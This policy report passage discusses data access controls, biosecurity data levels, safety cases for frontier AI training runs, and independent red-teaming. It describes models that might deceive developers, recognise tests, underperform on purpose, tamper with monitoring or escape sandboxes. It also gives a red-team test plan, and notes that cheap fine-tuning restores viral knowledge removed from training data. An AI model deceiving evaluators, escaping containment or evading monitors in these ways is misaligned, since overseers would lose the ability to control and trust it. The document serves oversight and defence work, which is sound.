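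UK Biobank banned four hospitals and, at the government's request, closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. In *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, chief executive Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September, at first with no downloads and then with limited downloads after manual checks. Researchers were still waiting in mid-September. By December, a staged reopening was under way, according to a notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

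The older copies are a bigger problem than the three listings. Before August 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data to their own computers. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted it. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit deletion, but no auditor can prove that no copy survives. Its best way to enforce deletion is to restrict future access. Collins told institutions that they would get back onto the platform only if they had met their obligations, including deleting data from projects that had ended.

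### When the output is a trained model

A model trained on patient records may memorise some of them and reproduce them when prompted. Someone checking a table of results can look for rows that describe individual patients, but a file of model weights has no such rows.

Data holders handle this risk differently. UK LLC, which runs an enclave for long-term British health studies, does not let any AI model leave. It also bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained weights, so a developer could not use the enclave to refine an existing model. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) treats a generative model's parameters as a derivative of the data. Under its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers may share such a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the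 project closes. NIH describes these restrictions as a temporary pause.

UK Biobank is more permissive. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers share a trained model unless it could reproduce participants' data or something equivalent, and the researchers judge whether it could. That looks lenient now that UK Biobank's oversight committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that people could extract participants' data from trained weights.

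All three rules are meant to stop records from leaking. A safety rule would have to go further, because a model that has memorised nothing can still be dangerous. For example, a model that has learned how viruses generally evade immunity might apply that to a virus that wasn't in its training data. The permitting body would need to test the model's abilities before releasing it from the enclave, or keep it there and let approved users send it questions.

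### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling newly created pathogen data according to what an AI model could learn from it. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay open.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels | Most biological data |
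| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Viral genomes and protein structures |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Tests of which species a virus can infect |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Genomes labelled with the effects of their mutations |
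| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Measurements on variants with enhanced properties |

The restrictions would tighten with each level. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tools such as hardware keys, access logs, limits on download speed and decoy records that raise an alarm when someone opens them. For the most sensitive data, they want enclaves, with a ban on exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard material. They say more than 100 researchers connected with the 50th-anniversary Asilomar conference endorsed some kind of data controls.

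Each developer now decides for itself what data to leave out. Euronews (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, as saying that developers have no expert-backed guidance and make their "best guess".

The most specific objection from supporters of open science is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and that Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Data on how mutations affected infection and immunity would probably have been at level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how far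 the virus would spread. A government could instead keep data on a new pathogen open until the panel restricted it, but by then the data might already be public and impossible to withdraw.

Cost is another objection. The medical informatics association AMIA (2026), commenting on NIH's draft rules for controlled data, warned that rigid security standards would burden poorer institutions. But well-run controlled access could get more data into use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data is already fragmented and hard to combine, and proposes managed access partly to fix this.

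The levels are also based on the unsettled assumption that a model learns dangerous skills mainly from functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or a mutation does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if sequences turned out to be enough for a model to learn dangerous skills.

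### Does leaving data out work?

Maiwald and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They used ESM-2, a type of protein language model that learns to fill in hidden parts of a protein, much as a text model learns to predict words. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They trained some on all the data and others on versions without viral proteins.

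Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks, and the loss grew with model size. In one task, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers scored how well the ranking matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model scored 0.124 lower on viral proteins than the unfiltered one. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

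The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The filtered model scored only 0.018 lower on the family that includes influenza, so this filter would do little to keep a model from understanding pandemic flu.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further, or fine-tuned them, on the viral proteins that had been filtered out of their training data. This restored almost all of the lost performance. Even the most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took only 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

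Earlier work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering on a text model with 6.9 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues report that filtering lowered the model's performance on questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that undoing it took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. That is far more than it takes to undo safeguards added after pretraining, but they estimate that it would still cost less than $100.

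The evidence from Evo 2, an openly available genome model, is harder to interpret. Its developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned it on human viruses, and it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and coronavirus variants that escape immunity. But nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning restored.

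Compute thresholds would not catch this kind of fine-tuning. Restoring the largest protein model took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/400,000 of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Even its pretraining took only about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the rule of thumb used earlier. The remaining obstacle is getting the data, but most viral sequences are already public. Filtering would be much more useful if the missing data were hard to obtain, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for new functional data. These experiments did not test whether withholding functional data works.

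### Offering data and compute together

UK Biobank's platform supplies data and computing power, so a single decision can cut off both. When it closed in April, researchers lost access to the data and the platform ended all running computations. UK Biobank later promised to extend projects and computing credits by six months. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with it before it reopened.

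A permitting body could add a safety case to terms like these. The approved data would be available only on the approved machines, and the operator could meter the training and hold the finished weights until testers had examined them. This is less certain to work for very large models. Bloomfield and colleagues note that health enclaves are proven for ordinary research but not for large training runs, and UK Biobank had to exempt some imaging researchers because its platform lacked the tools they needed.

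The US government's Genesis Mission might be a place to try conditions on training data at a larger scale. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the mission's aim as building AI systems trained on massive scientific datasets to speed up research.

### Which conditions are enforceable

A data holder can enforce conditions while the data stays on machines it controls. It can refuse an application, close an account, or withhold a file or a model trained on those machines. It still needs a working check on what leaves the machines and a way to verify who is using each login.

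Once a data holder has handed over a dataset, it has to trust the developer to keep most of the conditions. It cannot see whether the developer has deleted its copies, kept to the approved purpose or shared a model's weights. It can punish a breach by refusing further access, but only if it discovers the breach and the developer still wants something from it. Inspectors would also need to examine the training set to check a developer's promise to leave hazardous data out of pretraining.

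Data conditions therefore suit a narrow class of new and dangerous biological measurements, provided the rules and the enclave are ready before laboratories start sharing the files. For general-purpose frontier models, the permitting body will have to rely on conditions on access to compute.

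## Writing and publishing a safety case that can support a decision

To decide when to release the compute it controls, a permitting body needs a document it can reject. A safety case is easier to reject than a description of the developer's safety measures, because a safety case makes a specific claim that can turn out to be unsupported, while a description commits the developer to very little.

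### The parts of a safety case

The top claim of a safety case should be narrow enough to be proved wrong. For example, a developer might claim that nobody using its products will get help that brings them much closer to making a biological weapon. The scope specifies the model's version, users and tools, and the date the claim expires.

The sub-claims might be that a filter recognises dangerous requests, that users cannot get round it, and that it is switched on for everyone. For each one, the developer supplies evidence and argues that the evidence is good enough. It also lists its assumptions, which it relies on but has not shown to be true, and the defeaters it knows of, with an answer to each.

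A safety case needs evidence that a safeguard is running as well as evidence that it works. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded its February verdict.

The argument is also easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which test evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template has no step explaining why those tests would have revealed such a risk.

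*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0. The writers of a safety case set out the case for the claim, then the case against it, and then the doubts they could not remove. Barrett and colleagues add a search for simplifications and a check on whether each is true enough for the decision. One such simplification is treating a model as fixed for a week of training, although every update changes it slightly.

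### Where the practice came from

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system that should have prevented this, but staff had come to follow it loosely.

Before the public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, inspectors mostly checked platforms against detailed rules, and they worked for the same government department that promoted oil production. In 1990, Cullen recommended that each operator identify its own hazards, show in a safety case how it controlled them, and submit the case to a separate safety regulator for acceptance. Parliament's 1992 regulations made this compulsory.

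Feakins and colleagues trace the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The Cullen inquiry later established it offshore, where an operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case. Conditional release would put a developer in much the same position.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the first design until they retire the system. Most of the work on AI treats the safety case as a justification for deployment, which a developer writes after training. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions throughout its design, not because it did not crash in tests.

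### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

In 2024, Clymer and co-authors sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into types, and the AI Security Institute has built on their scheme. Three matter most here: the model cannot cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model can be trusted not to try.

The simplest argument is an argument from inability, which holds that the model can't cause the harm. The developer tests the model on tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to complete, and shows that it fails them by a wide margin. The developer also has to show that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's skills. If the safety case is for a step of training, it has to forecast how far those skills will grow. This argument is becoming harder to make for some risks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a leading developer would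 struggle to argue that its models are unable to attack other companies' computers.

A developer who argues from safeguards accepts that the model, or somebody misusing it, could cause harm without them. The evidence comes from attacks on the safeguards, which measure how often a red team gets a harmful action past the monitor and how long staff take to respond. Much current monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a detection rate measured on last year's model may overstate the rate for this year's.

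Once a model might be able to defeat the safeguards, the developer has to argue that the model can be trusted. That requires evidence about how the developer trained the model, how the model behaves when no one appears to be watching, and perhaps what happens inside its network. This evidence is the weakest of all, because a model that intended to deceive its developer would try to produce the same results as an honest one.

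Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes a similar progression. A case that a model will not commit sabotage "may initially be relatively simple" and rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to combine monitoring, limits on the model's access, capability tests, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

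### A worked case: one more week of training

Suppose a developer is two weeks into a reinforcement learning run planned for five weeks on the 100,000 chips from the earlier example. Testers have examined the latest checkpoint. The developer now asks for a third tranche of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and claims that the run may continue to the next checkpoint.

In full, the top claim might be that seven more days of training, in a named data centre with no connection to the internet, are very unlikely to lead to serious harm outside the company, either through the model's own actions or through theft of its weights. It rests on five sub-claims:

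| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | The case is void if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities will stay within the range the safeguards can handle | Tests of both weekly checkpoints, with extra training to bring out hidden skills; last week's forecast compared with the result | Abilities could jump during the week, or the model could have underperformed in the tests | A daily test gives a score above the forecast range |
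| The model cannot reach computers outside the sandbox | Outsiders' inspection of the network; a log of break-out attempts | A permitted tool, such as a store of software packages, could offer an indirect way out | Anyone finds an unapproved connection, or a serious flaw in the sandbox |
| Staff will notice harmful behaviour and stop the run in time | Trials with harmful actions planted among ordinary ones; timed drills, some at night | The monitor could miss behaviour unlike the planted examples | Nobody answers a high-priority alarm within 15 minutes |
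| Nobody can steal the weights | A break-in test by outside specialists; access logs | An employee with legitimate access could copy them | A large transfer leaves the data centre without explanation |
| Training is not teaching the model to deceive or sabotage its developer | Tests of behaviour; a review of sampled transcripts and of the tasks that earn reward | The model could recognise the tests and behave differently in them | Staff confirm that the model hid an action or tampered with monitoring |

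The developer has to answer each defeater. For the package store, it could replace the live service with a frozen copy inside the sandbox and invite outsiders to attack that copy. An undiscovered flaw might still exist, and this goes on the list of remaining doubts. The permitting body then decides whether it can accept those doubts for one week, which is easier than deciding whether the model is safe in general.

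Each condition in the last column should be something a log or meter records, and meeting it should stop the run without further discussion. Otherwise the developer will argue about what an alarm meant while training continues. The run can restart once the developer repairs the safety case and the permitting body accepts the repair.

Timing deserves more attention than it usually gets. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models offline, halts a job automatically if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But a person has to give that order, and if staff have 15 minutes to answer an alarm, nearly all of the delay comes from them and a faster switch makes little difference. Barrett and colleagues had to deal with the same gap between detection and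 response in their own example, and with the possibility that a model's abilities grow while a claim is still in force.

### How much confidence the parts give the whole

Suppose the permitting body is 95 percent sure of each sub-claim. If the five are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others, the probability that all of them hold is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

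If a safety case depends on five independent claims and the permitting body is 95 percent sure of each, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one is false. To be 95 percent sure of all five, the body would need to be about 99 percent sure of each. In a more detailed case with 25 sub-claims, each at 95 percent, the chance that all are true falls to 28 percent.

A false sub-claim does not always lead to harm. For example, the sandbox could have a hole that the model never finds. The 77 percent is the probability that the argument holds as written, which is still reasonable to consider before releasing 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute.

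The five sub-claims are probably not independent. If a model can recognise tests, its scores could mislead the developer about its abilities, its honesty and how well the monitor catches it, which would undermine three of the sub-claims together. Without the independence assumption, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. Clustered failures push it towards the top of that range, which seems reassuring.

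A shared cause of failure weakens safeguards that are supposed to back each other up. If the sandbox and the monitor each have a 5 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.25 percent of the time. If the failures share a cause, such as one badly secured computer that controls both, the figure could be as high as 5 percent, which is twenty times as high. A safety case should therefore list single faults that would defeat several sub-claims at once.

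Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar problem. One of its main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", but each of the four supporting arguments supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that could hide its aims from tests would weaken two of the four, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of current ones. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its analysis.

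The percentages are also judgements rather than measurements. In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in this kind of argument and found that each could produce implausible results. It would be unwise to write "95 percent" into a statute as the test for granting access. The arithmetic is more useful for identifying a safety case whose conclusion is stronger than its parts support.

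### What developers and governments do now

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are the closest existing document to the worked case, since they concern reinforcement learning runs. According to 卜, they require the safety case to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the senior staff with veto power, including the head of safety and the chief scientist.

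The guidelines still apply after the run starts. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run. Executives answer for the case in their performance reviews. The company must also keep unalterable records of its agents' actions.

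OpenAI's guidelines include most of the elements of a safety case, including conditions that void it. They fall short on independent review and public disclosure. Every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI. The company's oversight committees and auditors may see the case, but OpenAI promises the public only the results of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

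Anthropic publishes much more of its reasoning. Its policy requires risk reports that explain how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards fit together. The August report is 186 pages long. Its argument about sabotage and loss of control rests on eight numbered claims, which together use all three kinds of argument: that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are probably not badly misaligned, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were. The report also has a limitations section. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

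Anthropic did draw a practical conclusion from the report. It said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the report assesses models that Anthropic had already trained and was using, and is not a request for permission. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate, but says it cannot commit itself to the stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry unless its competitors follow them too.

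Outside reviews of these reports have been useful but slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. In that time, the developer in the worked example could have completed its five-week run three times. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning.

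The AI Security Institute has published sketches of safety cases, including one that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills and one that safeguards would contain an untrustworthy model. Researchers can copy and criticise these sketches, but they describe hypothetical systems, and no developer has to submit one. Companies that build products on frontier models would also benefit from safety cases for the models themselves, but Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not make these available.

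The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement for a safety case. Developers that sign it must send a model report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also includes any reports from independent evaluators. These requirements are a good outline for a safety case. But the report is due only before release, when training has usually finished, and the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve it.

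### Does writing a safety case make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to prove that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Leveson thinks that engineers find more hazards when they try to show that a system is unsafe. A common example is the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft, which missed the hazard that killed 14 people in 2006.

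Leveson also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases are effective, and there is still little. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but safety cases may not be the reason. The same reforms brought a new regulator and new rules on fires, explosions and escape, and the oil companies had good reason to be more careful anyway. Nobody has randomly assigned some platforms to write safety cases and others to follow a rulebook, and serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison between countries to show much.

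Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from writing them badly. Feakins and colleagues call a document "paper safety" if it merely confirms a decision already made. They say a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so that the findings can change the design. According to them, Greenblatt has argued that safety cases for frontier AI harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk.

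That reply is fair but incomplete, because developers under commercial pressure will often write safety cases badly. A more practical answer is to pay someone to argue against the safety case. OpenAI does this internally with a dissenting report, but the report's writer depends on OpenAI for a salary. Outside red teams can make the opposing argument with less to lose.

There is a little evidence that writing a safety case can change a design. Barrett and colleagues wrote one for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Looking for defeaters led them to revise the system and the decision as well as the argument. This was a desk exercise, and it shows what a safety case can do when the people writing it favour the method.

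The main alternative is a rulebook, but Leveson's objection is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can write detailed rules for a pressure valve because they know how valves fail. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. As long as that is true, a permitting body has to judge arguments. It can still guard against confirmation bias by refusing any case whose authors found no serious defeaters, and by using fixed rules where good ones exist, as they do for much of computer security.

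Leveson did not have to consider that a language model can write a fluent safety case in minutes, including plausible defeaters, and that an executive can sign it without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues would require decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason from it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. They designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. Anthropic also anticipates in its policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence.

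### How much to publish

A permitting body could publish the full safety case, a redacted version, or a summary with a confidential annex that only the body and the independent evaluators read. Full publication gives critics the most evidence to examine. A summary protects the most secrets, but outsiders can check little more than whether its conclusions sound reasonable.

The reviews of Anthropic's reports show some of what a critic can catch. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument from February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence,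 including its own tests.

Readers with only the public text can find errors of this kind if the developer publishes its data as well as its conclusions. They can also notice a hazard that nobody considered, or compare a forecast with what happened. But checking whether a log is genuine or a filter is switched on requires access to the company's systems, so publication cannot replace independent evaluators.

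Some details are dangerous to publish. A list of weaknesses in a sandbox would help an attacker, and a precise account of what the monitor looks for would help anyone trying to avoid it. Test questions and descriptions of traps can end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models better at recognising when they are being tested. Developers also want to protect their training methods. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact training methods and the identities of organisations it works with. Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix on the contents page of its February report.

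The terms on which outsiders may discuss secret material matter almost as much as the redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers of that review therefore know how much to discount it. Conditional release should require at least the terms of the November review.

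It also helps to limit the claims a developer can base on secret evidence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose three tiers of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Authors would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If that were dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel and publish a summary. If they could do neither, they could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A permitting body could likewise disregard evidence that no outsider has examined when deciding whether to grant access to compute or training data.

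With weekly hold points, the public has no time to comment before each decision. The developer could publish the main case some weeks before the run begins, then at each hold point add a few pages on what has changed. Comments that arrive too late for one tranche could still affect the next.

### What other regulators publish

Medicines regulators publish a lot, including the reasons for their decisions. The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment report on each new medicine, whether it recommends approval or refusal, and information on applications that companies withdraw. For many medicines, it also releases the clinical reports the company submitted, with personal data and some commercial details removed.

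The US Food and Drug Administration publishes its reviewers' reports after it approves a drug, but it long kept its refusal letters confidential and left companies to describe them. In 2015, Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 14 percent of the agency's criticisms. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company said so. The agency began publishing the letters in 2025.

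Nuclear regulators publish more of the applicant's own argument, apart from security details. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts most of a reactor application online, including the safety analysis, and a company that wants to withhold trade secrets must justify this in a sworn statement. The Commission also publishes its own evaluation. When it refused Oklo's reactor application in 2022, it said publicly that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the systems meant to prevent them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes its assessments but usually not operators' full safety cases. However, companies proposing a new reactor design in Britain publish their submissions and answer public comments.

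Other industries publish less. Aviation authorities publish an aircraft's certificate and any special conditions, but the manufacturer's safety assessments stay confidential. Britain's offshore regulator does not routinely publish safety cases either, though operators must consult the crew's safety representatives when preparing one.

The American nuclear practice looks like the best model for frontier AI, because the applicant has to justify each thing it keeps secret and everything else is public. It needs one change for refusals that describe a security weakness the developer hasn't fixed, since those details would help thieves. The permitting body should announce these refusals at once, with its general reasons, and release the details when the developer has fixed the problem or after a set number of months. Without such a rule, the public would learn about refusals mainly from the companies,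 which would probably leave out a lot, judging by the drug makers' press releases.

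## Commissioning independent red-teaming

The developer chooses most of the evidence in a safety case, so a permitting body needs outsiders to attack the case. The body can buy this testing as a service. The specification should state which claims the testers will attack, what they may see, whom they answer to, how long they have, and what happens when they find a problem.

### Tying each test to a claim

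Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of a typical red-team claim, that outside testers found the model gave no help with weapons above the threshold of concern. They say developers almost never publish the test protocol or their reasons for the threshold, so a reader cannot tell what would have counted as a failure. For research papers, they propose a claim inventory that lists each safety claim, its scope and the material needed to check it. A permitting body could use the same list to specify the red-teaming it commissions.

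For each claim, the body and the testers should write down in advance the result that would refute it. Otherwise the developer can explain away a bad result, or the testers can keep searching until something looks alarming. For the five sub-claims in the earlier example of one more week of training, the order might look like this:

| Claim | Test | Access the testers need | Result that refutes the claim |
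|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities will stay within the forecast range | Give a checkpoint extra training, then set it dangerous tasks | The checkpoint, without its refusals | Any score above the range |
| The model cannot leave the sandbox | Specialists work from inside the sandbox and try to get out | Network plans and an account inside | One connection to an outside computer |
| Staff will notice harmful behaviour and stop the run | Plant harmful actions at random times, some at night | The monitor, its logs and permission to plant actions | More misses than the case allows, or one response slower than 15 minutes |
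| Nobody can steal the weights | Try to copy out a dummy file of the same size | The site and an ordinary employee's login | The file leaves the building |
| Training is not teaching deception | Read training transcripts and study the tasks that earn reward | Training logs, internal activations and staff | A confirmed deception that the developer's own review missed |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, will organise its current work at OpenAI around examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

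The testers should design their own tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and a developer that writes its own evaluation can choose an easy one without meaning to.

### What the testers need to see

Testers with only the public interface can find out what a customer could get from the model. But they learn little about its abilities, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it. To measure those abilities, they need a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some testers models with fewer safeguards, early checkpoints, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

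Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, can give evidence of things the model does not write down. Training logs record what the model did and which behaviour earned reward. Staff can explain which logs matter and what has gone wrong before. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Outsiders cannot repeat every experiment. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. For very expensive experiments, a permitting body could accept this kind of review instead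 of a full repeat if the reviewers could order a rerun.

The timing of access matters too. Outsiders used to test mostly the final checkpoint, which is too late for the same reasons that a gate at public release is too late. Apollo Research, which would gain work from earlier access, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model.

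Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system.
- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.
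- At level 3, they take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems, processes and risks.
- At level 4, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them in any way that matters.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Conditional release should require level 2, because at level 1 a developer could satisfy the testers with well-chosen logs. Even at level 2, the permitting body would have to trust that the developer had not set out to deceive the testers, so it needs a heavy penalty for lying to an evaluator.

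### Who selects, pays and can dismiss the testers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a reasonable minimum: evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues would add public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot choose an auditor for its leniency, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

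Payment is the hardest part of commissioning red-teaming to get right. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers and never makes payment depend on the result, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it a further reason to stay on good terms with developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

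A permitting body could solve much of this by charging the developer a fixed fee and hiring the red team itself. It would choose from a list of accredited testers, and only it could dismiss them. The developer could object to a named person on security grounds, but the body would make the decision, which developers usually make now. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI had to approve each member of the team, although Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment for the work.

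Publication terms have improved. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing. Anything they produced with an unreleased model was confidential, and so was the contract itself. In 2026, Transluce was free to publish its terms with OpenAI. It controls the text of its report and may disclose when OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested but did not get.

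Transluce still may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would not work for conditional release, because every model at a training gate is unreleased. Redaction can also remove most of the evidence that makes a finding convincing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. The testers should always send the unredacted report directly to the permitting body.

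### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and admitted six people from METR in October. They have company equipment and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

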